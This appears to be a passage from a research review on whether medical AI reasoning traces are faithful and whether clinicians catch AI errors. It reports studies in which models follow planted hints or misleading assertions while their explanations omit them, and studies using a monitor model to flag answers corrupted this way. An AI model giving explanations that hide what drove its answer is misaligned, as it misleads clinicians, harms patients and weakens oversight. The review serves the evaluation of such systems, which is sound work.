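The counts come from matching words. When a language model was used to classify by meaning instead, the figures in the third row were 70.9% for HuatuoGPT-o1 and 48.4% for the DeepSeek model.

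The third row, which Xu and colleagues treat as their main evidence that the trace is detached from the answer, does not support so strong a conclusion. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and agreed that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually reasonable. A good trace can also leave out a patient's new age if age makes no difference to the treatment. The fourth row is more worrying, because the answer changed and the trace did not mention the edit that apparently changed it. Some of those changes may be due to instability, since even a trivial rewording can change a model's answer.

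Afolabi and colleagues tested whether the evidence a model cites affects its answer. They had three commercial models explain their answers to 100 MedQA questions in up to five steps, with each step quoting a passage from the question. They blanked out one quoted passage at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer, which they interpret as a sign that the models were rationalizing. But exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and a doctor would often give the same answer with one of them missing.

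They also report that removing a passage corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong. For GPT-5, this result rests on very few cases, because the model originally got only eight of the 100 questions wrong.

### Planted hints

Hints provide clearer evidence, because the researcher knows what influenced the answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to each question. When the hint was wrong, GPT-5 chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the wrong hint in about half the cases, while the other two models' explanations almost never did.

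These were explanations written for the user, and a raw trace may reveal more. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) compared the two in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, using 8,627 questions and two kinds of misleading line: an invented piece of clinical evidence for a wrong option, and a bare assertion that the option was correct. They tested two models with open traces, R1-14B (another DeepSeek model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and one without, GPT-5.4.

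All three models followed the bare assertion more often than the invented evidence. R1-14B chose the false option 73% of the time after an assertion and 63% after invented evidence. The figures were 62% and 43% for gpt-oss-120b, and 49% and 21% for GPT-5.4. Attributing the assertion to an authority raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the asserted option by 71 points, while attributing it to the patient raised the rate by 4. The hospital equivalent of an authority's assertion might be a wrong diagnosis that staff have copied from note to note until it looks established.

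On a subset of 1,153 questions, a language model checked whether each text mentioned the misleading line. A human annotator who labelled 100 items agreed almost perfectly with the model's labels (kappa 0.94). Reasoning traces omitted the line in 2% to 19% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of line. Final responses omitted the bare assertion in 73% of cases for R1-14B, 93% for gpt-oss-120b and 87% for GPT-5.4. Of the responses that did not mention the assertion, 61% to 88% had adopted it. A clinician who saw only the response would therefore often get a medical explanation for an answer that the model had taken from someone else's claim.

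The misleading line can influence a trace that never mentions it. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 traces in which R1-14B had adopted the false option without mentioning the line. They cut each trace at every fourth sentence, attached the opening part to the same question with the misleading line removed, and sampled 30 answers. Any shift towards the false option then had to come from the reasoning itself. The false option typically reached a probability of 50% about a third of the way through the trace when the line had given invented evidence, and nearly three-quarters of the way through when it had been a bare assertion. The experiment had no comparison traces from unaltered questions, so the later rise with bare assertions may partly reflect when the model normally commits to an answer.

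These 40 traces influenced the answer but did not show what had initially steered the reasoning. A test that only cuts traces short would count them as causally important, even though they were unfaithful.

Linzmayer and Elhadad also used GPT-4.1-mini as a monitor to detect answers that a misleading line had corrupted. When given guidance on what to look for, it caught 78% of them from an open trace, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It caught at most 32% from final responses. Companies behind the leading commercial models usually withhold the full trace, so a hospital would often have only the response to monitor. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's chain of thought had become harder to monitor.

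### Removing the correct option

A model that has learned to match a vignette to a familiar answer should be less accurate when that answer is removed. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, sampled 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of them. Six models, prompted to reason step by step, then answered both versions.

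| Model | Original | Altered | Drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 (3–19) |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 (11–30) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 (18–39) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 (24–47) |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 (28–51) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 (27–51) |

Performance fell least for the two reasoning models at the top. The intervals are only a rough guide, because their endpoints correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 74, not 68. Bedi and colleagues may have calculated them on a slightly different set.

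These drops show that the models are fragile, but they do not prove that the original reasoning was a rationalization, because the altered question is a different task. A model can choose nitrofurantoin by recognising one good treatment, but to choose "none of the other answers" it has to reject every other drug on the list, including any that a doctor might accept as second best. A model could reason soundly to nitrofurantoin, find that it is missing and pick the closest alternative. It may also have learned from exam questions that "none" is seldom right. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* says it is unclear whether the models lack logical reasoning or just fail to apply it reliably.

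A small drop is ambiguous too, because a model that links "pregnant" and "burning on urination" with nitrofurantoin could choose "none" just because that drug is missing, without considering the other options. Bedi and colleagues scored only the answers, so their results don't show whether a model took this shortcut or carefully eliminated each option. Reading the traces would help a little, but a model that took the shortcut could still write out reasons for rejecting each drug.

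Afolabi and colleagues found that changing the position of the correct option had almost no effect. They gave the models three worked examples in which the answer was always B, followed by a question where it was not. The models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. Xu and colleagues report a large effect for the older GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy fell from 77% to 39% when they shuffled the options. Such a large drop from reordering alone is surprising, and someone should repeat the test before drawing conclusions about the model's reasoning.

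### Starting from a wrong statement

The last test puts the error into the reasoning. Thapa and colleagues began each model's output with a phrase such as "Hmm, I think the answer is", followed by a wrong option and an expression of doubt, then let the model continue. They used three wordings and averaged the results over 11 sets of biomedical questions.

| Model | Normal accuracy | After a wrong start |
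|---|---|---|
| MedReason-8B | 50.4% | 24.4% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, imitation only | 51.9% | 32.6% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, with reinforcement learning | 52.9% | 45.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.7% | 68.0% |
| o4-mini | 74.4% | 74.3% |

MedReason, a medical model trained to imitate worked reasoning, copied the planted answer 86% of the time. That figure must be a share of its errors, since it still answered 24.4% of questions correctly.

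The two HuatuoGPT-o1 rows are encouraging for answer-only rewards, since the version with reinforcement learning lost 7.7 points and the version without it lost 19.3. Thapa and colleagues suggest that this training teaches a model to recover from misleading steps, but their own training runs support this less clearly. A Llama model that had imitated traces from DeepSeek-R1 lost 10.8 points after a wrong start. It lost 11.6 after further training with GRPO, or 15.3 if the further training was instead imitation on the same hard questions. Another model, trained by reinforcement learning alone, lost 17.0. In these runs, answer-only training preserved the robustness gained from imitation but did not add to it.

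Training models more directly to recover from a wrong start worked better. Thapa and colleagues began about a quarter of the training traces with a wrong statement, followed by reasoning that overcame it. With this training, the Llama model lost 4.9% of its accuracy after a wrong start, down from 19.3%. They used this method in their own models, BioMed-R1.

A large drop in accuracy after a false sentence is planted in the trace is evidence that the model was using the text. A model that ignored its trace would show no drop, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish it from a model that detected and corrected the mistake. A clinician would want a model whose answer depends on the sound steps in its trace and that rejects false ones. Testing for this requires both cutting and corrupting the same traces.

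### Whether an unfaithful trace can still be useful

Some would reply that faithfulness is the wrong thing to demand. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe nitrofurantoin needs a good argument for it, and the argument is just as good if the model wrote it after reaching its answer. Similarly, a mathematical proof can be valid even if the mathematician guessed the theorem first. Xu and colleagues allow for this view by distinguishing whether a trace is decorative, unfaithful or useful. A trace is decorative if it does not drive the answer, and unfaithful if it also misdescribes what did. Even a decorative trace can be useful if it helps a reader check the answer. Xu and colleagues claim to have shown only that the traces they tested are decorative.

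The reply is right about single decisions, as long as the reader can check the argument. Answer-only training can also make the argument harder to check. SR fell on 17 of the 40 Stanford tasks, and a trace too vague for a verifier to follow is of little use to a doctor, whether or not the model relied on it.

The value of a physician's check also depends on how often it passes arguments for wrong answers. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and the check passes the arguments for 90% of its right answers. If the check also passes 60% of the arguments for wrong answers, an approved answer has an 86% chance of being right, only slightly above the 80% without a check. If it passes just 10% of them, the chance is 97%. A model that can write a convincing case for any option tends to get more of its wrong answers approved, and the tests with planted hints suggest that current models can do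 this fairly well.

Auditing a model also takes more than checking one argument. A hospital that approves a model has to predict what it will do with patients nobody has reviewed yet, so the hospital needs to know what determined the earlier answers. If the model chose nitrofurantoin because a note in the record named the drug, a clinician who checks its argument about bladder infections and finds it sound will not learn that the model could fail when a patient's notes are wrong.

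## Whether clinicians catch errors when they review AI output

Physicians who grade traces for a study have a form to fill in and know they are looking for errors, whereas at work they have a patient waiting and must decide whether to act on the answer. The danger at work is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence. Researchers measure it by giving clinicians AI output that contains errors and counting how often they accept the errors. Some of these experiments also varied how much explanation came with the answer, and only those can show what a trace adds.

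### What review can add

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. Clinicians review every answer and accept 95% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. They therefore accept 855 right answers and 60 wrong ones, so 93.4% of the accepted answers (855/915) are right. If the clinicians also see the model's reasoning traces, they might accept 80% of the wrong answers because the traces are persuasive, or only 30% because the traces are easy to check.

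| Review | Right answers accepted (of 900) | Wrong answers accepted (of 100) | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 90.0% |
| Answer alone | 855 | 60 | 93.4% |
| With a persuasive trace | 855 | 80 | 91.4% |
| With a checkable trace | 855 | 30 | 96.6% |

Only the ratio of the two acceptance rates matters for the last column. The odds that an answer is right are 9 to 1 before review. For accepted answers, they are multiplied by 0.95/0.60, giving about 14 to 1. If clinicians accept right and wrong answers equally often, accepted answers are no more likely to be right than unreviewed ones, however carefully the clinicians read.

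Clinicians also reject right answers during review, which the last column doesn't show. When they see only the answer, they reject 85 answers, 45 of which are right. A trace that helped them recognise right answers would be useful even if it never helped them catch a wrong one.

### Errors that reviewers let through

Several recent studies measured how often clinicians miss errors in AI output but did not test whether an explanation helps. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in using and criticising AI. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as their usual references. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three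 of the six recommendations. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), is dated about three weeks before the trial began.

Physicians with error-free recommendations put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose recommendations included planted errors. The second group saw errors in only three of the six cases. If their performance on the other three was unaffected, their accuracy on the cases with errors fell to about 62%. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors, so the effect on physicians who read the bad advice was probably even larger.

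Every participant in this trial had 20 hours of AI training, which did not prevent automation bias. Ashoo (2026) writes in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* that the training made no difference to the bias, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show that. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

Ashoo also describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians reviewed medical information from GPT-4o in simulated encounters. They detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of them detected none. The clinicians did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher. More experienced doctors might do better, but a hospital cannot assume that they would.

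How many errors clinicians catch also depends on the kind of error. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a paediatric emergency department that compared ordinary template documents with drafts by an open-weight language model. Researchers randomised 153 children, and the analysis covered 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. Doctors removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. The 95% intervals calculated from these counts are 61% to 93% and 13% to 48%, so the gap is unlikely to be chance.

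The difference makes sense because a doctor who has just seen the child will notice a symptom the child never had. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to spot because it looks like ordinary medical language. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. None of the errors in the final records was rated as seriously consequential, and families understood both kinds of document about equally well. These errors were in summaries rather than chains of reasoning, but a reasoning trace can also contain invented symptoms and wrong expansions.

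### When outcomes contradict the AI

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors learn from experience when a system is wrong. They ran two online experiments, with 105 and 118 doctors. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI had supposedly labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a drug and half as having low sensitivity. The doctor chose whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

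The patients' labels had no bearing on whether they recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Drug works | Drug is useless |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
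| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The doctors' choices limited what they could learn. In the second experiment, doctors on average left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, which gave them little basis for comparison. But they left about 19 of the "low sensitivity" patients untreated, saw most of them recover, and still rated the useless drug at 47. In the first experiment, neither the doctors' attitudes to AI nor their trust in this system predicted how often they gave the drug.

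The task was much simpler than real clinical work. The doctors had no medical history, no explanation of the labels and no warning that the system might be unvalidated. Vinas and colleagues recruited them through an online survey platform and relied on their word that they were doctors. The problem may not be specific to AI, because members of the public made the same mistakes in an earlier study that did not attribute the labels to an AI. Still, the result suggests that a doctor who uses a model for months may not discover its errors by watching how patients do.

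### Experiments that varied the explanation

The best-known early test of AI explanations is a randomised vignette study by Jabbour and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023). According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the study found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. A written explanation should give clinicians more to check than a visual one, since it contains medical claims and an argument.

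Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested written explanations on 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans, typing in a diagnosis rather than choosing from options. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. One group had no AI help, and the other three each got GPT-4 output in a different form: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The errors in the output were GPT-4's own, not planted by the researchers.

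The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group with the brief output. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. Their figures on how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 do not fully support this conclusion. The counts in the table are reconstructed from the published percentages and group sizes.

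| Output | Same diagnosis when GPT-4 was right | Same diagnosis when GPT-4 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | 89% (320 of 360) | 28% (34 of 120) |
| Ranked list | 75–88%, depending on the explanation | 78% (163 of 210) |
| Step by step | 92% (340 of 368) | 30% (28 of 92) |

Radiologists avoided more errors with step-by-step reasoning than with a ranked list, but no more than with the brief output. They usually followed the ranked list even when its first choice was wrong. If a model were right 90% of the time and radiologists accepted its answers at these rates, about 96.5% of accepted answers would be right with either the brief output or step-by-step reasoning. With the ranked list, only 90% or 91% would be right, so review would barely improve on the model's own accuracy.

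Part of the 7.2-point difference may come from GPT-4's own accuracy. It was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it gave the brief output, and one extra right case could account for as much as 4 or 5 points. The radiologists were also slightly more willing to follow right answers that came with reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning still did better after a statistical adjustment for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But in the cases where the diagnosis and explanation were equally correct in every format, the scores were 94.0% and 89.6%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

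The radiologists were also less accurate than GPT-4 working alone, so those in the step-by-step group must have rejected right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Review can therefore reduce accuracy, but it can still be useful because the model may do worse on other patients.

Spitzer and colleagues also recorded whether each explanation was correct. Radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 in 90.8% of assessments when both the diagnosis and the explanation were correct, and in 94.0% when the diagnosis was correct but the explanation was not. Some of them may have noticed the flaw and agreed with the diagnosis anyway, but their diagnoses don't show whether they did. A hospital that monitored only how often doctors override the model would therefore miss these flawed explanations.

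With 23 radiologists in the group, these percentages are possible only if 8 of the 16 correct diagnoses had an incorrect explanation. That makes U, the share of correct answers with unsound reasoning, 50% for this output, with a 95% interval from 28% to 72%. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the researchers prompted it to explain its answers rather than training it with answer-only rewards. Its explanations were also short, averaging 189 words, compared with 63 for the brief output. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how doctors would handle a long raw trace.

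Less experienced readers may be easier to mislead. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions with help from an AI. Explanations made the students more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The radiologists in the other experiment averaged almost 14 years of medical experience, which may be why step-by-step reasoning did not make them noticeably more likely to follow wrong answers.

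When physicians see the AI's suggestion also matters. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a dermatology experiment with nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians. Physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement, especially when a language model's explanation came first. Asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's answer is therefore an easy safeguard, but it can also make the AI less helpful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy if they came before physicians had formed a hypothesis and did little afterwards.

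### When doctors can check the evidence

A model can make its explanation easier to check by citing sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied how 46 dermatology physicians used CORA, a system that does this. Each physician first answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

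In 48 decisions, the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%) when they judged that none of the sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they judged that at least one source did.

Every physician saw the citations, so the study does not test whether showing them helps or harms. Chanda and colleagues also did not randomise which answers appeared supported. Physicians who were already unsure may have been more likely to see support in a source, and the questions in the two groups may have differed in difficulty. The first figure is still encouraging for checkable explanations, because these physicians nearly always stuck to their own judgement when they looked at the evidence and found that it did not support the answer.

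The second figure suggests a risk in rewarding models for supported claims. A model trained this way, such as MedAgent-R1, may cite sources that support its claims even when its answer is wrong, and the physicians in the dermatology study had the most trouble rejecting wrong answers of that kind. Still, CORA was right more often when most physicians saw support in at least one source (92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise).

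Some other evidence supports showing clinicians the reasoning. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), physicians lost trust in a model when its reasoning departed from their own line of inquiry, even though the diagnosis seemed correct. They could not have noticed this difference from the answer alone. There is also evidence for the opposite view, since the doctors in *Deciphering Diagnoses* accepted more diagnoses when an explanation accompanied them.

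Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the error can be checked against the patient's chart. A doctor can check an invented fever in seconds, much as the emergency doctors removed most of the unsupported statements. Nothing in the chart contradicts the false claim about nitrofurantoin and kidney tissue, so the claim makes the recommendation sound better informed to a doctor who does not look it up.

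### Limits on auditing in practice

A reasoning trace can't help clinicians catch errors if they don't have time to read it. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), the researchers withheld reasoning traces from the clinic's primary care physicians, mainly because the traces were too long to review before seeing patients. They also doubted that the traces would improve diagnosis, partly because the model's confidence in them was not associated with accuracy. That doubt is reasonable, but the study didn't test it because the physicians never saw the traces.

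A doctor reading about 240 words a minute could finish one of the step-by-step explanations from the radiology experiment in under a minute. An average response from CLR-voyance-8B is about 8,300 characters, or roughly 1,200 to 1,400 words, and would take the same doctor five to six minutes to read, without checking any of it. The physicians in the automation-bias trial had 12.5 minutes for each whole case, including making their own diagnosis.

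Long traces are also hard to follow. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a study not specific to medicine, users said that long chains of thought were repetitive and poorly structured. They lost track of how premises led to conclusions when the model corrected itself or changed direction, which reward-trained models often do. Some users checked the initial plan, others looked for key assumptions, and others watched for repetition as a sign of trouble. Two clinicians who each spend three minutes on the same trace may therefore check different parts of it. This would add to the disagreement that physicians show even when they grade whole traces carefully.

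Checking a trace properly takes longer than reading it. Ashoo divides the work into three steps: confirming that the cited sources exist and contain the claimed information, that the model interpreted them correctly, and that the conclusion follows and fits the patient. For the pregnant woman, a doctor could quickly find a guideline that recommends nitrofurantoin. Checking that the recommendation covers the second trimester takes more effort, and deciding whether her normal examination rules out a kidney infection takes more still. A doctor who completes all three steps has largely worked out the treatment independently, so Ashoo reasonably asks how much work the AI has saved.

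Clinicians are most likely to miss errors outside their own specialty. A family doctor is most likely to consult a model about an unfamiliar disease, where a false claim is also hardest to recognise. Among the physicians who graded GPT-4V, those who were worse at answering the questions themselves tended to find fewer flaws. Spitzer and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning raised subspecialists' accuracy by 13 points compared with no AI help, but they measured this on cases in each radiologist's own subspecialty.

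Products that show a summary instead of the raw trace reduce reading time but can remove evidence an auditor needs. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's tests, the traces usually mentioned the planted assertion, but most final responses left it out. The raw trace is therefore more informative, although it too may omit what determined the answer.

Despite these limits, physicians are accountable for any harm from their use of AI under a 2024 policy of the US Federation of State Medical Boards, which Ashoo quotes. Hospitals can measure how well review works instead of assuming that a signature proves it. Yesil recommends comparing the model's unedited drafts with the final records to find the errors that survive. In the discharge trial, clinicians missed 16 of the 22 wrong abbreviation expansions, even though they edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts.
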